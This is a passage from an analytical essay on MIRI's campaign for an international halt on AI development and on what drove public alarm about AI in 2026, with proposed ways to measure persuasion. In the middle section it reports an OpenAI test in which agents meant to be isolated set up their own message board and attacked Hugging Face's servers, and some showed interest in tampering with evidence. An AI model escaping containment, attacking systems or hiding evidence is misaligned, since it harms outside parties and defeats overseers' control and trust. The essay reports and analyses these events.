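The demand is the same, and both MIRI's home page and the treaty leave the length of the halt open. "Pause" is still a risky word for a halt that might last decades, because a senator who hears it from a volunteer may assume the halt would last months.

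In its newest memo, MIRI argues that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, will probably soon be self-sufficient and able to operate outside human control. MIRI was responding to the suggestion that a company or government could unplug a rogue agent. If MIRI is right, the off-switch it has asked for since 2024 would have to be in place before such agents existed.

### How far the Overton window moved

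In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". The proposal is close to the halt MIRI seeks. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. In a poll released with the statement, about two in three American adults said nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable.

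Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047, objected that the statement did not explain how a ban would work, and that making one work would be difficult. Scott Alexander and others defended the statement, arguing that agreement on the goal gives people a reason to work out the details. MIRI published its draft treaty the next month, providing at least one detailed answer to Ball's objection.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that pausing made no sense while rivals raced ahead. In June it wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". These positions are consistent, since a company that won't stop alone may welcome an arrangement that stops everyone. The June statement resembles MIRI's off-switch more than its halt. It also required little of Anthropic,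 because no government was offering such an option. A month later the company ran a commercial about asking "hard questions". Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, pointed out that the commercial implied AI might kill everyone.

At the end of July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had gone rogue during one of its tests. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other set up their own message board. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and got their code running on its servers. One in five showed an interest in tampering with the evidence. Yudkowsky and colleagues noted that an outside investigation in August found the incident was much worse than OpenAI's first account implied. Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

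In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a long post on X. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would be as careful.

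Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Within days Coxon's post had over 150 million views, and the country singer Sheryl Crow was urging her Instagram followers to take him seriously. The heads of frontier companies then called for a slowdown themselves, which drew even more attention to the subject (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

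A company head could now propose a worldwide slowdown without seeming eccentric. The heads had signed a sentence about extinction in 2023 that left them free to carry on, but by 2026 some of them wanted help in slowing down. Their companies were still not slowing much. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated the incidents, but OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

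It is less clear that public opinion moved as far. In October 2026 AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. But in a survey a year earlier, before any of the incidents, about two-thirds of American adults already opposed building superintelligence without proof of safety. The two surveys used different questions, so they don't show whether support for restrictions rose. The main change may have been that AI got more attention. A late 2026 issue of AI StopWatch reported that AI stories had passed 13% of all headlines in a day, above the previous record of 11%.

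### What the American government did

Federal action was much milder than the public mood. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six AI companies joined it, according to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and their commitments are voluntary. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters (2026) reported that they had until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

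In early November Trump told Reuters that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave America far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

Outside auditors are useful to anyone who wants to know what happens inside these companies. Advocates of compromise had been winning similar measures in the states, and these commitments lack the legal force of the Illinois law. They don't limit how large a model a company may train, and because they are voluntary, a company that lost interest could abandon them, much as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause.

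Two other developments came nearer to what MIRI wants. The government restricted Anthropic's Fable model after its release and later lifted the restrictions, which showed that officials would intervene against a single product. In September, the United States and China began a dialogue on AI. Scher and colleagues had suggested that the two governments start with a joint declaration and shared information, so talks are a plausible beginning, though most diplomatic dialogues never lead to inspections of data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had urged cooperation in April, went further and called for a ban on superintelligence.

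Duleba predicted that officials who understood the danger would pass drastic laws. Trump calls the danger a hoax, so his position doesn't refute that prediction. But public alarm, open warnings from company staff and a well-publicised incident, all at the same time, didn't convince him, and he is the official whose agreement is most needed for an international halt.

### Three explanations for the alarm

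MIRI can claim some credit for the alarm. It had warned for years that AI would escape its makers' control, the book's story of Sable had anticipated the summer's break-ins, and members of Congress had praised the book to MIRI. But in the months after the book came out, an interviewer still introduced Soares as someone who had kept warning after everyone else lost interest. If MIRI's messages had been enough on their own, the alarm should have come sooner.

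Another explanation is that AI itself became more frightening. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings caused concern within a small community and then faded. In his account, the Hugging Face attack and a run of striking results, including one by OpenAI in mathematics, made people more receptive to such warnings, and an ordinary resignation then set off widespread alarm. Lambert has no stake in MIRI's success, since he considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing.

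A member of the Effective Altruism Forum described such a change of mind in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*. The writer, who works for an AI safety organisation, had helped to make a video about MIRI's book but was "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book itself. The idea that an AI would decide to escape during a laboratory test had seemed ridiculous, and the writer had put the chance of disaster at 5–15% without quite believing it. After the Hugging Face attack, the writer came to think that a serious loss of control was likely unless society responded, and no longer trusted the companies to regulate themselves. Flying over a city, the writer still thought it would probably be there in fifty years.

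This is good evidence that an incident can do what a book could not, but weaker evidence that the book, or MIRI, had no effect. The same writer had read Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism in 2022 and found it intellectually convincing and frightening, though not frightening enough to do much. When the agents escaped, the writer already had an explanation for why an AI would try to escape. Someone without that background might have seen only an embarrassing security failure. The writer also works in AI safety, and so is unlike most of the public. One commenter's turning point was a different document, an investigation into Anthropic by the research group METR.

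The remaining explanation is that people believed the insiders. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he could not have been talking up the company to make himself rich. Such a sacrifice is unusually persuasive because people often suspect AI companies of warning about their power in order to advertise it. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought it obvious that resigning in public works. He and Alexander disagreed over whether campaigners should focus on getting researchers to stop and raise awareness. Alexander still supported a global pause but thought too many people were insisting on individual refusal.

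Yet several researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, and the public had largely ignored them. People may have been readier to listen this time because of the incidents, the support from Hubinger and Marks, or both. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, added growing anger about data centres and fear for jobs to the possible reasons. She also criticised Coxon for offering no new evidence of wrongdoing and no law to support. MIRI could at least offer its treaty, which had been online for ten months when people began asking what to do.

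The explanations also overlap. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had feared AI before he joined either company and had help from an experienced network of campaigners. Lambert gave a milder account, in which Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal and probably asked sympathetic groups to share his post. Lambert considered this normal practice and thought nobody had expected the post to spread so far. Even if Goertzel is right, Coxon could have feared AI for years and still learned something from working inside the companies.

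His account does make it harder to separate the insiders' influence from MIRI's. Many people in AI safety first read the argument on Yudkowsky's LessWrong, and Hubinger did research at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. MIRI may therefore have influenced events in 2026 mainly through people it had reached long before it hired a communications staff, which would be a success for its warnings but not for its 2024 strategy.

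### Evidence that could separate them

OpenAI disclosed the attack at the end of July, the damaging outside investigation appeared on 26 August, and Coxon resigned less than two weeks later. These events were too close together for a monthly poll to separate their effects.

Howe and his colleagues have built a more detailed measure from about 3,400 articles and videos on AI collected since January 2026. They have a language model list up to four assumptions behind each one, then group and rank the assumptions every week. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and the suspect was reportedly worried about extinction. Afterward, articles that took the danger seriously became slightly more common, but articles that dismissed it as fearmongering or a sales trick soon outnumbered them. Howe warns that the method is crude. The collection also starts four months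 too late to show what happened when the book came out, though he could analyze older articles the same way. The comparison would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the result chose the articles.

MIRI could test the effect of its advertising more cleanly by buying cinema and outdoor ads in ten cities chosen at random from twenty similar ones. The news about rogue agents and resignations would reach all twenty equally, so a later difference in how many residents supported a halt would be due to the campaign. The website already asks people for their town when they sign.

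Researchers could measure how the causes combine by randomly giving people MIRI's argument, an account of the Hugging Face attack, both or neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for a halt was 5% with neither, 8% with the argument alone, 15% with the incident alone and 30% with both. If the effects just added together, support in the last group would be 18%. The other 12 points would come from the combination, so it would make no sense to divide them between MIRI and the incident. The Forum writer's experience suggests that the real result might look like this. Testing Coxon's statement as well would take eight groups, which an online survey could easily handle.

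The best evidence about the insiders is what they wrote before they became famous. Researchers could ask the 1,300 employees who signed the July letter when they began to worry and what they had read or seen, then check the answers against dated posts and emails. People tend to change their accounts of their own past after a dramatic event, and an engineer who now attributes their worry to the rogue agents may have been recommending Yudkowsky's essays in 2022.
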